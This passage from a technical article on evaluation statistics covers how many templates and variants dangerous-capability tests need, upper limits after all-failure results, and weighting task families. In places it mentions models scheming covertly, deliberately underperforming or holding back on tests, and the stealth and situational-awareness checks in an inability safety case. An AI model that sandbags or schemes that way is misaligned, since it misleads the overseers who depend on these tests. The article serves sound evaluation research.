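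A modest change to the generator fixed this. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to collect coins placed anywhere in the level. In testing, too, a few variants that change a previously constant feature can reveal more than thousands that change only what the generator already varies.

Today's language models have trained on far more than 100 levels' worth of examples, so they are closer to the well-trained agents. Still, a test designer can't tell from the template alone which variants a given model will treat as the same problem.

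### Three checks for a shared skill

No single check settles whether two items need the same skill, but three are practical.

To check whether a changed parameter tests a different skill, the tester can write out the solutions to the original and changed items and compare the steps. This is easy and needs no test results. However, it compares the designer's solutions, and the solver may take another route, as the agents that ran past the coin did. The answer also depends on how finely the tester divides the steps, such as whether borrowing counts as a separate step in subtraction.

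**Correlated results within one model.** The tester takes many templates, gives one model an original and a changed version of each, and asks whether it succeeds and fails on the same templates. Suppose the results for 40 templates look like this:

| | Changed version solved | Changed version failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Original solved** | 20 | 8 |
| **Original failed** | 2 | 10 |

The correlation is (20 × 10 − 8 × 2) / √(28 × 12 × 22 × 18), or about 0.50. Even if both versions test a single skill, the correlation could not reach 1, because the model solved 28 originals and only 22 changed versions. With those totals, the highest possible correlation is 0.72. Chance also lowers the figure, since a model may fail a problem it would solve on a second attempt.

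The fair comparison is with the correlation between the same model's scores on two ordinary fillings of each template. If that correlation is 0.55, the change has made the problems harder without separating them much from the originals. If it is 0.9, the changed problems probably require a different skill. With only 40 templates, though, either figure could easily be off by 0.2.

This check needs a mixture of successes and failures. Evolve-CTF's unchanged exercises can't provide one, because the models solved 98% of them.

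**Correlated results across models.** The tester gives the items to many models and checks whether the same models succeed on both. This is the easiest of the three methods to run on a large scale, since leaderboards publish results for thousands of models, but it is the hardest to interpret.

*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) applied the idea to 22 benchmarks, with more than 8,400 model evaluations. Its measure, effective dimensionality, is calculated by splitting the differences between models into uncorrelated patterns. If pattern *i* accounts for a share λᵢ of the variation, the effective dimensionality is 1/Σλᵢ². Three equal patterns give 3, while patterns with shares of 80%, 10% and 10% give 1/(0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01), or about 1.5.

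One benchmark tests function calling, the ability to issue correct commands to software, in 20 categories. The categories collapsed into seven groups, and the individual test items had an effective dimensionality of 1.5. Scores on simple calls in Python, Java and JavaScript correlated at up to 0.84, and Sha and Zhao conclude that the three languages test the same skill.

That may well be right, but the correlation alone doesn't show it. On MMLU-Pro, an exam with 14 subjects, the scores for two subjects correlate at 0.95 on average. If a higher correlation meant more similar skills, subjects as different as biology and economics would be more alike than the same simple call in two programming languages.

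General ability explains much of this. Strong models beat weak ones at almost everything, so scores on even unrelated subjects correlate across models. If half the models in a group have a 20% chance of solving any item and the other half have an 80% chance, two single items correlate at 0.36 across the group, even when each model's results are independent from item to item. Two subject scores, each averaged over 100 items, correlate at 0.98, because averaging removes most of the chance variation and leaves the gap between strong and weak models.

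A tester can reduce this effect by comparing models of similar overall ability, but this can create the opposite distortion, because among models with the same total score, one that does better on some items must do worse on others. The choice of models can even reverse a correlation. Scores on a mathematics benchmark and a reasoning benchmark called MuSR had a correlation of −0.64 in a set of 188 well-known models, but about +0.5 among 4,576 models. Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal largely to the different mix of model sizes, although the negative correlation in the smaller set remained after they adjusted for size.

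Comparing sets of tasks on the same models is more informative, because general ability affects both sets. On BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, 100 tasks that all used one software library had an effective dimensionality of about 18, while tasks spread over seven libraries had about 19. When Sha and Zhao instead chose the 100 tasks with the most similar patterns of success and failure, the figure fell to about 10. The libraries a task uses, its difficulty and the length of its solution together explained only about 11% of the variation in how strongly tasks correlated. Changing the topic had little effect, and the logic of the task seems to have mattered more. Absolute values are less reliable. The full benchmark had an effective dimensionality of 29, but only eight or nine patterns were stronger than chance would produce, and at most two or three appeared consistently when the researchers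 split the models in half.

Different templates can also overlap, and so can whole benchmarks. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran eight models, each with two sets of software for acting on a computer, on 6,627 agent tasks from 54 benchmarks. A single factor explained most of the variation in scores. The researchers picked 12 benchmarks, and each of the other 42 had a correlation of at least 0.7 with one of them. Within a benchmark, three representative tasks were enough to rank the 16 combinations of model and software almost as the full set did, with an average correlation of 0.92.

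These figures overstate the overlap in skills. The eight models ranged from very small to the best available at the time, so general ability would have largely determined the ranking on almost any selection of tasks. With only 16 entries to rank, two per model, some sets of three tasks will also match the full ranking by chance. The variation between benchmarks is more informative, since three tasks gave a correlation of 0.99 on WideSearch, whose tasks are similar, and 0.75 on CyberGym, whose tasks are more diverse.

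The earlier calculation of an effective number of tasks treats templates as independent draws, an assumption that fails when templates overlap. If a template about toys and one about stamps need the same procedure, the test covers fewer skills than it has templates. But two skills may be separate even when scores on them are highly correlated across models, because developers may train most models on both. A particular model could still have one skill without the other, which matters to someone measuring that model's breadth.

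### When a variant counts as a new task

The three checks suggest a rule. A changed item earns a place as a new task if it meets two conditions:

1. The tester can name a step that the change requires and the original doesn't.
2. In models like the one under test, success on the original and success on the changed item come apart more than they do between two ordinary fillings of the template.

The new step then counts once, however many items contain it.

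The first condition excludes changes that only lower scores, such as clutter or bigger numbers, unless the tester can say what else they require. The second excludes steps that seem distinct but always go together in practice. It is restricted to similar models because a poorly trained agent can fail almost any new level, so every CoinRun level would otherwise count as a separate task.

Obfuscating the code tests a different skill on the 13 exercises where the solver has to read it, because the solver must first unpack it. Models that could nearly always solve the plain version usually failed the obfuscated one. Obfuscation doesn't test a different skill on the three exercises where running the program is enough, and changing the names doesn't on any exercise.

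The phone-bill problem from GSM-Symbolic is harder to classify. The first added clause introduces a third price band, so the solver multiplies minutes by a price once more and adds the result. This makes the problem longer but adds no new kind of step. The second clause introduces a discount on larger bills, so the solver has to compare the bill with a threshold and calculate a percentage. A model could handle the price bands perfectly without being able to do either.

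The published averages for such clauses give a rough test of the second condition. Suppose an ordinary problem takes four steps with equal, independent chances of success. GPT-4o's score of 94.9% on the ordinary variants then implies a 98.7% chance of success per step. With one added clause its score fell to 93.9%, about the drop expected from one more such step. A second clause lowered it to 88.0%, the drop expected from five more steps. For Phi-3-mini, the first clause lowered the score as much as four or five more steps would, and the second as much as about ten. o1-preview scored at least as high with one or two added clauses as it did on the ordinary variants.

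For GPT-4o, the first added clause seems to test the same skill as the original question, and the second seems to test a new one. The evidence is thin, because the added clauses differ from template to template and averages can't show whether the failures cluster on discounts. A tester with the individual results could check that, or give the model the discounted price and see whether its score recovers. If applying a discount is a separate skill, adding a discount to all 100 templates and drawing 50 variants of each would produce 5,000 more questions but test only one additional skill.

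## What failure on many variants proves about a dangerous capability

A generator can produce thousands of items for a test of a dangerous capability, and a model that fails them all looks very safe. Statisticians can calculate the highest success rate that is still plausible when a model has had no successes. For variants, this rate depends heavily on how many templates the failed items came from.

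### The limit after n failures

Suppose a model has the same chance p of solving each item and the items are unrelated. The chance that it fails all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a system fails all n variants, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is about 3/n. At any higher rate, the chance of n straight failures would be less than one in twenty. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" in 1983 for doctors interpreting trials in which no patient had a bad reaction. According to *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, it takes 29 trials without the dangerous event to bring the limit below 10%, 299 to bring it below 1%, and 2,995 to bring it below 0.1%.

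The true success rate may be far below the upper limit, or zero. But even a low limit isn't necessarily safe. At a success rate of 0.3%, someone who can make 1,000 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

*R-BED* limits the formula to trials that are independent and come from the conditions in which people will use the system. Variants of one template are usually not independent.

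### Twenty templates with fifty variants each

In a hypothetical example, a tester writes 20 templates for break-in tasks and draws 50 variants of each, and the model fails all 1,000. The tester wants to know how often the model would solve the wider class of tasks that the templates represent.

If the 1,000 results are independent, the upper limit is 0.30%. If the variants of a template always succeed or fail together, the tester effectively has only 20 observations, and the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 13.9%.

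Real tests usually fall somewhere between. Under the beta-binomial model described earlier, with an overall success rate θ and ρ = 0.5, the chance that the model fails all m variants of one template is

(1 − θ) × (1 − θ/2) × (1 − θ/3) × … × (1 − θ/m).

Raising this to the 20th power gives the chance of failing every variant, which drops to 5% when θ is about 3.3%. This value of θ is 11 times the limit for unrelated results.

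Under the formula, the first variant of a template counts as one full trial, the second as about half a trial, the third as a third of a trial, and the fiftieth as a fiftieth. Fifty variants of one template therefore count as about 4.5 trials, and the whole test as about 90. If the tester spreads the same 1,000 attempts over 200 templates with five variants each, each template counts as about 2.3 trials and the whole test as about 457, which makes the limit 0.65%.

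| ρ | Limit with 20 templates × 50 variants | Limit with 200 templates × 5 variants |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| 0.1 | 0.86% | 0.36% |
| 0.3 | 1.9% | 0.49% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 0.65% |
| 0.8 | 7.2% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 13.9% | 1.5% |

A tester with 200 templates can be quite wrong about ρ without much harm, since the upper limit stays between 0.3% and 1.5%. With 20 templates, the limit can vary 46-fold depending on ρ, and with a single template it varies even more. If a model fails all 500 variants of one break-in task, the rule of three gives a limit of 0.6%, but the limit is about 41% at ρ = 0.5 and 95% if the variants all succeed or fail together.

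The 0.30% limit on the model's average success rate holds only for new variants of these same 20 templates. The rate on any one template could still be as high as 5.8%, because only 50 of the failures come from it. An inability argument must also cover tasks outside these templates, because an attacker won't choose targets from the tester's list.

### Why the effective number of tasks gives the wrong limit

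One shortcut is to put the effective number of tasks into the simple formula. At ρ = 0.5, the effective number for the 20-by-50 test is 1,000/25.5, or about 39. But this gives a limit of 7.4%, more than twice the beta-binomial figure.

The shortcut is unsound because the effective number describes the precision of an average. The limit after zero successes depends on something else, the chance that a template produces no success at all, and ρ alone doesn't determine it. Two patterns with the same ρ of 0.5 show how far apart the answers can be:

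- The model has no chance on most templates and a roughly even chance on the rest. Fifty variants would almost certainly expose a template of the second kind, so the only worry is that the tester's 20 templates included none. Such templates could make up 13.9% of the total, which puts the limit at about 7.5%.
- The model always solves a few templates and has the same small chance on every variant of all the others. A thousand attempts would probably have produced at least one lucky success, so the limit is only about 0.6%.

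The first pattern is the worst case for this ρ, and the shortcut happens to give a figure just below that pattern's. With 200 templates of five variants each, the shortcut gives 0.89%, but no pattern with ρ = 0.5 allows more than 0.77%. The shortcut is therefore neither a reliable upper bound nor a good estimate.

The beta-binomial model also assumes that no template is strictly impossible, so its limit keeps shrinking slowly as variants accumulate. If some templates really are impossible for the AI system and others are fairly easy, the limit soon stops shrinking. A cautious tester can report the worst case for a stated ρ alongside the beta-binomial figure.

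### Where a value for ρ can come from

If a system fails every attempt, ρ can't be estimated from the results, because they don't vary. Ordinary error bars shrink to zero, as they do for a perfect score, and the range given by Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian model depends heavily on what the analyst assumed about ρ beforehand.

One remedy is to use ρ from a comparable model that sometimes succeeds, such as a stronger model or the same model with hints. The match is never exact, and the earlier estimates for GSM-Symbolic ranged from 0.18 to 0.62 on the same 100 templates, so this ρ should be a range.

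A weak model's failures may also be more persistent than a stronger model's. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) tested a small coding agent eight times on each of 128 tasks, and it never solved 83 of them. Modified versions of the agent then made another eight attempts at each of the 83. Ten of these 664 runs succeeded, solving seven different tasks. The runs repeated identical tasks, so they aren't direct evidence about variants, but they show how little evidence repeated failure at one task can add. Eight failures also can't prove that a task is impossible for an agent, because an agent that solves it one time in ten has a 43% chance of failing eight times in a row.

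A tester can also use partial credit. If the grader records how many steps of each task the model completed, the scores will vary even when the model never finishes, and the tester can compare their spread within and between templates. However, results on early steps may be correlated differently from results on the last one. For example, a model might get into every machine in a family of tasks but always fail to find the password.

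Partial credit requires its own assumptions about how steps combine. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, studied tests that divide a dangerous task into milestones and start the agent from a prepared state before each one. They call a record with no successes a clean sheet. In their example, from a test that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2024, two Gemini models failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones.

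Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues asked how many attempts an agent could make in deployment before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. Based on the same 40 failures, the answer is at least 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but 10 if it keeps its progress. The claim these failures support therefore depends heavily on whether an attacker can save and resume.

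Both answers also assume that the success rates measured from the prepared states remain upper limits in deployment, whatever has happened before. A hidden common cause can make this false. Suppose one factor, such as whether the agent has a suitable tool, determines whether every attempt in a campaign succeeds, and it is favourable in 1% of campaigns. Multiplying the rates for two milestones gives 1 in 10,000, but the agent completes both in 1 campaign out of 100.

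Failures on different templates can also share a cause. If a bad prompt or a tight time limit makes every task fail, all 1,000 failures amount to one observation, and even the upper limit of 13.9% is far too low. Changing ρ can't correct for this, because ρ only measures correlation within templates.

Without a comparable model or partial scores, the tester has to assume a value for ρ and should say so. A short table of limits at several values of ρ, like the one above, lets readers apply their own assumption.

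### What a clean sheet is worth as evidence

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* examines how much an evaluation that finds no problems should change someone's beliefs. Its author, Bandana Kaur, works at APIsec Research Labs, which belongs to a company that sells security testing. The paper rates skilled, adaptive testing above fixed lists of prompts, a conclusion that suits such a company, but the calculations are simple enough for anyone to check.

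Kaur compares two hypotheses, a higher rate of harmful output and a lower one. The likelihood ratio is the chance of the observed result under the first divided by its chance under the second. After n prompts without harm, it is

[(1 − higher rate) / (1 − lower rate)]ⁿ.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a system has no failures on all 520, the result favours a failure rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by about 14 to 1. But it favours a rate of 0.05% over one of 0.1% by only 1.3 to 1, and shifting those odds tenfold would take about 4,600 prompts with no failures. A test with no failures is therefore good evidence against common failures but poor evidence against rare ones, and catastrophic failures may well be rare.

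These figures are correct only if the prompts are independent. Kaur warns in the section on clustering that benchmark prompts often come from a modest number of templates and groups of paraphrases. With 25 prompts per group, a within-group correlation (ρ) of 0.1 cuts the effective number of prompts to about 29% of the actual number. Any positive correlation makes a result of zero successes more likely at a given success rate, and therefore less informative.

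The 20-by-50 example shows how much evidence can be lost when failures are correlated. If its 1,000 failures were independent, they would favour a success rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by about 154 to 1. Under the beta-binomial model with ρ = 0.5, they favour the lower rate by less than 1.6 to 1.

When a system fails every variant, Kaur recommends reporting both the simple limit and one that allows for clustering, from either a beta-binomial model or generalized estimating equations. Generalized estimating equations need some successes because they estimate their quantities from the results. With no successes, only the beta-binomial model can be used, with a value for ρ taken from outside the results.

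#### The need for a positive control

A failed test is informative only if a capable model would probably have passed it. Kaur therefore calls for a positive control, in which the tester runs the same procedure on a reference model known to have the capability. If a procedure succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failure of the whole procedure shifts the odds towards safety by a factor of nine. If the rates are 90% and 85%, one failure shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

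In an argument that a model lacks a dangerous capability, a capable control model can expose impossible variants, broken tools and limits that are too tight, because these would stop it too. If the control model solves some variants and fails others, its results also give an estimate of ρ. But the control can't rule out that the model under test recognised the test and deliberately underperformed. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such reference models but almost never report their scores.

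#### Nine public disclosures

Kaur also did a preliminary review of nine public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, covering models from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4. Only one result came with both an exact count of harmful cases and an exact total, and none came with the information about dependence needed to interpret it. The sample is small and stops in 2025. Even so, readers of those documents couldn't have done the calculations in this section, although the developers presumably had the data.

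### What inability arguments ask of their tasks

The cyber template by Goemans and colleagues shows how test failures might support a claim of inability. It starts with risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. One example is a person without technical training who uses the AI system to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The developer picks at least the easiest risk models, reasoning that a system too weak for those is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. The developer then chooses proxy tasks, such as capture-the-flag exercises, and tests whether the system enables the untrained person to perform at the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

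The developer has to justify the coverage of its risk models, its tasks and its ways of running the test, mostly through expert opinion and experiments with people. Goemans and colleagues also warn that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to pick tasks on which the system does badly.

The template sets no minimum number of tasks or task templates and doesn't discuss correlation between them, though it lists "How many evaluation setups are enough?" as an open question. A developer could satisfy its wording with 500 variants of one exercise if experts agreed the exercise was representative. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which sketched an inability argument a month earlier, breaks the claim into separate dangerous capabilities but explicitly doesn't claim that its structure would be sufficient.

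Later work shows how hard it is to reach high confidence in such arguments. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied a formal method to a seven-part fragment of the cyber template. They treated the parts as independent and all necessary, so 95% confidence in the fragment's conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in each part. Few experts would be that confident that the proxy tasks represent real attacks.

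#### Eleven tests or three

Google DeepMind published an inability argument about scheming, the covert pursuit of goals the developer didn't intend. It argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro would need both stealth and situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances) to cause severe harm this way, and that the model lacked at least one. The evidence included five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

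*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines the argument and finds that nine of the eleven awareness tests check the same thing, whether the model notices that it must change a configuration file to complete its task. The other two each check something different, so the reviewers count about three distinct tests.

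A few failures put only a weak upper limit on a model's success rate. A model that failed eleven unrelated tests could still succeed on up to 24% of such tests, and one that failed three could succeed on up to 63%. The reviewers judged the awareness results to be moderate evidence that models lacked the specific behaviours tested, but only weak evidence that they lacked the awareness that matters in deployment. They declined to publish likelihood ratios, partly because the pieces of evidence overlapped.

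Overlap can also affect a whole method. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reworked the same argument and observed that its claims about stealth and awareness both rest on proxy tests. If models hold back on these tests, or if the tests don't resemble real use, both claims fail. The reworked version relies mainly on safeguards and states that there is a strong case for removing the inability branch.

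#### A developer's report

Developers use results like these in deployment decisions. In Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges from an older cybersecurity benchmark but completed none of the 13 in a newer version from start to finish. Google concluded that the model had reached the early-warning threshold but not the critical capability level.

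If the 13 challenges were unrelated and a random sample of their kind, the upper limit on the model's success rate after 13 failures would be 21%, so a model that solves one such challenge in six could still fail all 13. Besides counting failures, Google studied more than ten major cyberattacks to estimate how far AI could cut an attacker's costs, built in a safety margin, and kept its safeguards running. Its rule is to treat a model as dangerous if the evidence can't rule out that the model has reached the critical level.

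In the same report, Gemini 3 Pro scored 3 out of 11 on the situational-awareness tests. That score could mean the model sometimes notices a configuration file, or that it has all three of the abilities the reviewers identified. A breakdown by type of test would distinguish the two.

Google also retired its other cybersecurity tests because they added little to the main benchmark. This is sensible for tracking progress, but risky for arguing that a model lacks a capability, because a test whose results have matched the others so far may still be the only one that requires a particular skill.

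Findings that a model lacks a capability also go out of date, because even a thousand failures by one model are little evidence of what its successor can't do. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models went from completing apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 to completing tasks that typically need ten years' experience in 2025.

#### When one skill is enough

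Narrow testing is sometimes the right choice. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) distinguishes direct inability arguments, which rest on tests of the dangerous action itself, from indirect ones, which show that the model lacks a skill the action requires. If the action does require that skill, failure at it is enough to show that the model can't perform the action, however capable the model is elsewhere. Many variants of a few templates are useful here because the tester wants to be sure that the model doesn't succeed at this one skill even occasionally.

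The argument then depends on whether the capability is indispensable. The outside reviewers of the scheming case challenged that claim with two accidents. In 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital cost it more than $460 million in under an hour. Neither accident required stealth, so an AI system with similar access might not need stealth to cause similar damage.

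### One success and many failures

A defender of large variant sets can reply that one success refutes a claim of inability. Each variant gives the system another chance to succeed, so adding variants makes a capable system less likely to fail them all by chance, even if they all test the same skill.

Testing many variants is more likely to reveal a fragile skill than testing one. Suppose a model can solve 2% of the variants of a template. One randomly chosen variant has a 2% chance of revealing the skill, 50 have a 64% chance, and 200 have a 98% chance. Rerunning one variant 200 times could miss the skill if the model's success depends on the details of the task. Generated variants make it easy to search for a capability that appears only under certain names, numbers or layouts. An attacker who can rephrase a request will conduct the same search.

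The calculation changes if the model reliably solves a few kinds of task and fails at the rest. Suppose it can always solve 2% of the templates someone might write. A set of 20 templates then has a 33% chance of including at least one it can solve, whether we draw 50 variants of each or 5,000. If none of the 20 templates requires the skill, no variant of them can reveal it. For instance, the 24 versions of each exercise in Evolve-CTF all contain the original weakness, so they can't show whether a model could exploit a different one.

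A success also needs checking before it refutes the claim that a system lacks a capability. A grading error or a leaked password can produce a false success, and the chance of at least one grows with the number of variants. In Kaur's analysis, a reproduced success is stronger evidence when the procedure has a lower false-positive rate. If the procedure wrongly reports success 1% of the time, a confirmed finding favours capability by about 100 to 1. Failure on every variant is only weak evidence against capability if a capable model would succeed very rarely.

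Kaur also argues that a record with no harmful outputs can be stronger evidence than a record with one. With 520 prompts and possible harmful-output rates of 1% and 0.5%, the record with none carries about 1.4 times as much evidence. But both records favour the lower rate, because a rate of 1% would produce about five harmful outputs. The comparison concerns how often a model does something, whereas an inability argument concerns whether it can do it at all.

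Many published claims fall between saying that a model can't do a task and saying that its success rate is low. The template by Goemans and colleagues compares the system with human attackers and sets a threshold, so one solved exercise wouldn't refute a claim that follows it. If a model solves one of 1,000 unrelated items instead of none, the upper limit on its success rate rises only from 0.30% to about 0.47%. That result is consistent with a claimed rate below 1%, but it refutes a claim that the model can't do the task.

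## Dividing the test budget, weighting families and reporting the count

A test designer has to split the budget between writing new templates and running more variants of existing ones. The designer learns more from a new template, but a person has to write it, check its answer rule and, if no model can yet do the task, find a working solution. Another variant requires only the model's computing time and grading.

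### How many variants to run

Suppose a new template costs c_T, each variant costs c_v, and the test budget is B. The best number of variants per template, m, follows from the earlier formula for the variance of an average.

1. The budget buys T = B/(c_T + m c_v) templates.
2. The variance of the average score is p(1 − p) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m] / T.
3. Substituting for T gives p(1 − p)/B multiplied by c_T ρ + c_v(1 − ρ) + m c_v ρ + c_T(1 − ρ)/m.
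4. Only the last two terms depend on m. One grows with m and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal.

Setting them equal gives

m = √[(c_T/c_v) × (1 − ρ)/ρ].

If a template costs $1,000, a variant costs $10 and ρ is 0.4, then m = √(100 × 1.5), or about 12. Survey statisticians use the same formula to decide how many households to interview on each street.

The table shows what $50,000 buys at these prices, for a model that solves about half the items:

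| Variants per template | Templates | Items | Effective tasks | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 49 | 49 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 47 | 235 | 90 | 5.3 |
| 12 | 44 | 528 | 98 | 5.1 |
| 25 | 40 | 1,000 | 94 | 5.1 |
| 50 | 33 | 1,650 | 80 | 5.6 |
| 200 | 16 | 3,200 | 40 | 7.9 |
| 500 | 8 | 4,000 | 20 | 11.2 |

The last test has about 80 times as many items as the first but is less precise. The standard error hardly changes between 5 and 25 variants, so a rough guess at ρ is good enough. The formula gives 20 variants if ρ is 0.2 and 8 if it is 0.6, and either choice would work almost as well as 12 when the true value is 0.4.

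Prices matter more. If each attempt by an AI agent costs $200, the best number of variants per template falls to about three. A variant's cost also includes running every model in the test, so testing ten models at $10 each lowers the best number from 12 to about four. The best number is higher for simple word problems. With ρ at 0.45, the 50 variants per template in GSM-Symbolic are the right number if a template costs about 2,000 times as much as a variant, which is plausible when a model can answer for a cent and a person spends an hour on the template.

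### When the aim is robustness

The formula minimises the error in estimating an average over templates like those in the test. A tester who cares only about a fixed list of templates should write no new ones and use the whole budget for variants, because differences between templates then add no uncertainty.

Twelve variants are also too few to estimate a model's success rate on a single template precisely. If the model solves about half of the template's variants, the standard error is 14 percentage points with 12 variants and 5 with 100. By the rule of three, a tester needs about 60 variants to be 95% sure of seeing a failure that affects 5% of the template's variants.

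To measure a drop from the original questions to the variants, the tester should divide the items evenly between the two. If a template has one original and ten variants, and the true drop is the same on every template, the variance of the measured drop is proportional to 1 + 1/10 = 1.1, and nearly all of it comes from the single original. Five fillings from the original range of numbers and six from the new range also make 11 items, but the variance is then proportional to 1/5 + 1/6 = 0.37, which lowers the standard error by 42%.

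One test can serve both aims. With $50,000, a tester could write 40 templates instead of 44, run 12 variants of each, and spend the rest on 104 more variants of each of five templates, bringing those five to 116 each. The standard error of the overall average rises only from 5.1 to 5.3 points. The tester then has to average within each template before averaging across templates, or those five will dominate the score.

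The best number of variants per template is slightly different when the model will probably fail the whole test. At the same prices and ρ = 0.5, the formula gives ten variants per template. Under the beta-binomial model, the upper limit after nothing but failures is lowest at about 32 variants, but the gain is small. With a budget of $50,000, the limit is 2.0% with 32 variants and 2.3% with ten. If some templates are impossible for the model, further variants of them add nothing, so a cautious tester would stay near ten and write more templates.

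### Three ways to weight a family

Weighting affects the average score only when families have different numbers of variants, as they usually do in tests written by hand.

In a hypothetical test with one family of 16 tasks and four unrelated single tasks, a model solves 14 tasks in the family and one of the single tasks.

| Weighting | Weight of each task in the large family | Family counts as | Overall score |
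|---|---|---|---|
| Equal per task | 1 | 16 | 75% |
| Equal per family | 1/16 | 1 | 38% |
| 1/√(family size) | 1/4 | 4 | 56% |

All three scores are correct, but they measure different things. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) explain in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that equal task weights measure performance on a random task, while equal family weights measure performance on a random family. The square-root rule, which METR uses, is a compromise between the two.

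The compromise has a statistical justification for some families. A family of m tasks is worth m/[1 + (m − 1)ρ] unrelated tasks, and the square-root rule counts it as √m. The two agree when

√m = 1 + (m − 1)ρ, so ρ = (√m − 1)/(m − 1) = 1/(√m + 1).

The rule is justified for a family of 16 if ρ is 0.2, and for a family of four if ρ is 0.33, so no single value of ρ justifies it for every size. The rule also gives very large families too much weight. At ρ = 0.2, a family can never be worth more than five unrelated tasks, but the rule counts a family of 100 as ten.

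How much precision each scheme gives up depends on ρ. For the five-family test above, and assuming that large families are no easier or harder than small ones, the effective number of tasks is:

| ρ | Equal per task | Equal per family | 1/√(family size) | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 12.5 | 6.1 | 11.1 | 13.1 |
| 0.2 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 5.5 | 5.1 | 5.9 |

Weighting all families equally discards information, because a success rate based on 16 tasks is more reliable than one based on a single task. At ρ = 0.05, this wastes about half the information in the test. At ρ = 0.5, which is close to the estimates for GSM-Symbolic, it wastes very little, while weighting all tasks equally wastes half. Equal weight per template is therefore a sensible default for generated variants, and the square-root rule suits looser families whose tasks differ in more than their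 details.

When every family gets equal weight, a topic's total weight also depends on where the tester draws the family boundaries. Splitting the family of 16 into two families of eight doubles its weight under that scheme and raises it by 41% under the square-root rule. *Context is Key* (Williams, Ashok and colleagues, 2025) has 71 forecasting tasks, many of which share a data source. It gives each cluster of similar tasks equal weight so that a few heavily used sources don't dominate the score. It mostly groups tasks by source, but splits a source when its tasks test different abilities. All its solar-power tasks ask for a forecast of sunlight, for example, but they form three clusters. In one the model sees less than a day of past data, in another it also gets the cloud cover, and in the third it gets a tight upper bound on the answer. This split is reasonable, but it triples the weight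 of solar data.

Weighting every task equally has the same problem, because the score then depends on how many tasks someone wrote. A generator makes that number arbitrary, so an author could raise a model's score by running 500 more variants of a template it always solves. Family boundaries can at least be debated based on what the tasks require, and a tester can publish them before running any model. Reporting the score under a second weighting shows readers how much it depends on the choice of weights.

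### Families in METR's time horizons

METR's time-horizon estimates are the best-known use of family weights. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time, where length is how long a skilled person takes to do the task. METR fits an S-shaped curve of success against task length and weights each task by 1/√(family size).

In January, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks, up from 170 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The number of task families grew proportionally more, from 50 to 79, according to Zhao (2026) in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR's 95% range for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 110 to 1,268 minutes with the old set and narrowed to 170 to 729 minutes with the new one.

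These ranges come from a bootstrap that resamples families, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, so they reflect how much the results could vary with a different set of families as well as between reruns.

In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) reports that dropping the family weights changes the time horizons by less than 10%. Families have between 1 and 20 tasks but fewer than three on average, so the weights make little difference to most of them. The choice of tasks matters far more. Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model, had a horizon of about 12 hours on the full set and about 7 hours without the 34 tasks that METR had made public. Most of the gap comes from its high scores on five of those public tasks, all in machine-learning research. METR considers the task distribution the main source of uncertainty, often amounting to a factor of two in either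 direction.

The trend over time also depends on the tasks. For models released since 2023, the old task set gave a doubling time of 165 days and the new one gave 131 days. METR thinks the added tasks probably follow a slightly different pattern of difficulty, and concludes that it needs to define which tasks it wants to measure performance on, a decision that weighting can't replace.

#### Replacing the weights with a model

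Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. One of their statistical models drops the square-root weights, which they call a heuristic, and describes the correlation directly:

difficulty of a task = typical difficulty for its length + shift for its family + shift for the task itself.

Each shift averages zero. If the family shifts have variance τ² and the task shifts have variance σ², the difficulties of two tasks of the same length in one family have a correlation of τ²/(τ² + σ²). This correlation is the counterpart of ρ on the difficulty scale, so it would show whether METR's rule discounts large families by about the right amount. Nguyen and Fithian let both variances change with task length and plot only their combined effect, as a band around the difficulty curve. They don't publish a separate estimate for families, but someone could calculate one from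 METR's public data.

They do show how weighting affects their main comparison. They scored their two new models and a version of METR's curve on four measures of prediction under all three weightings, always testing on families that the fit had not used. Both new models beat METR's curve in all 12 comparisons. The weighting changed the winner only in a side comparison between two versions of METR's curve. The version with one slope for all AI systems beat the original in 11 of the 12 combinations of measure and weighting, and lost in one that used equal task weights.

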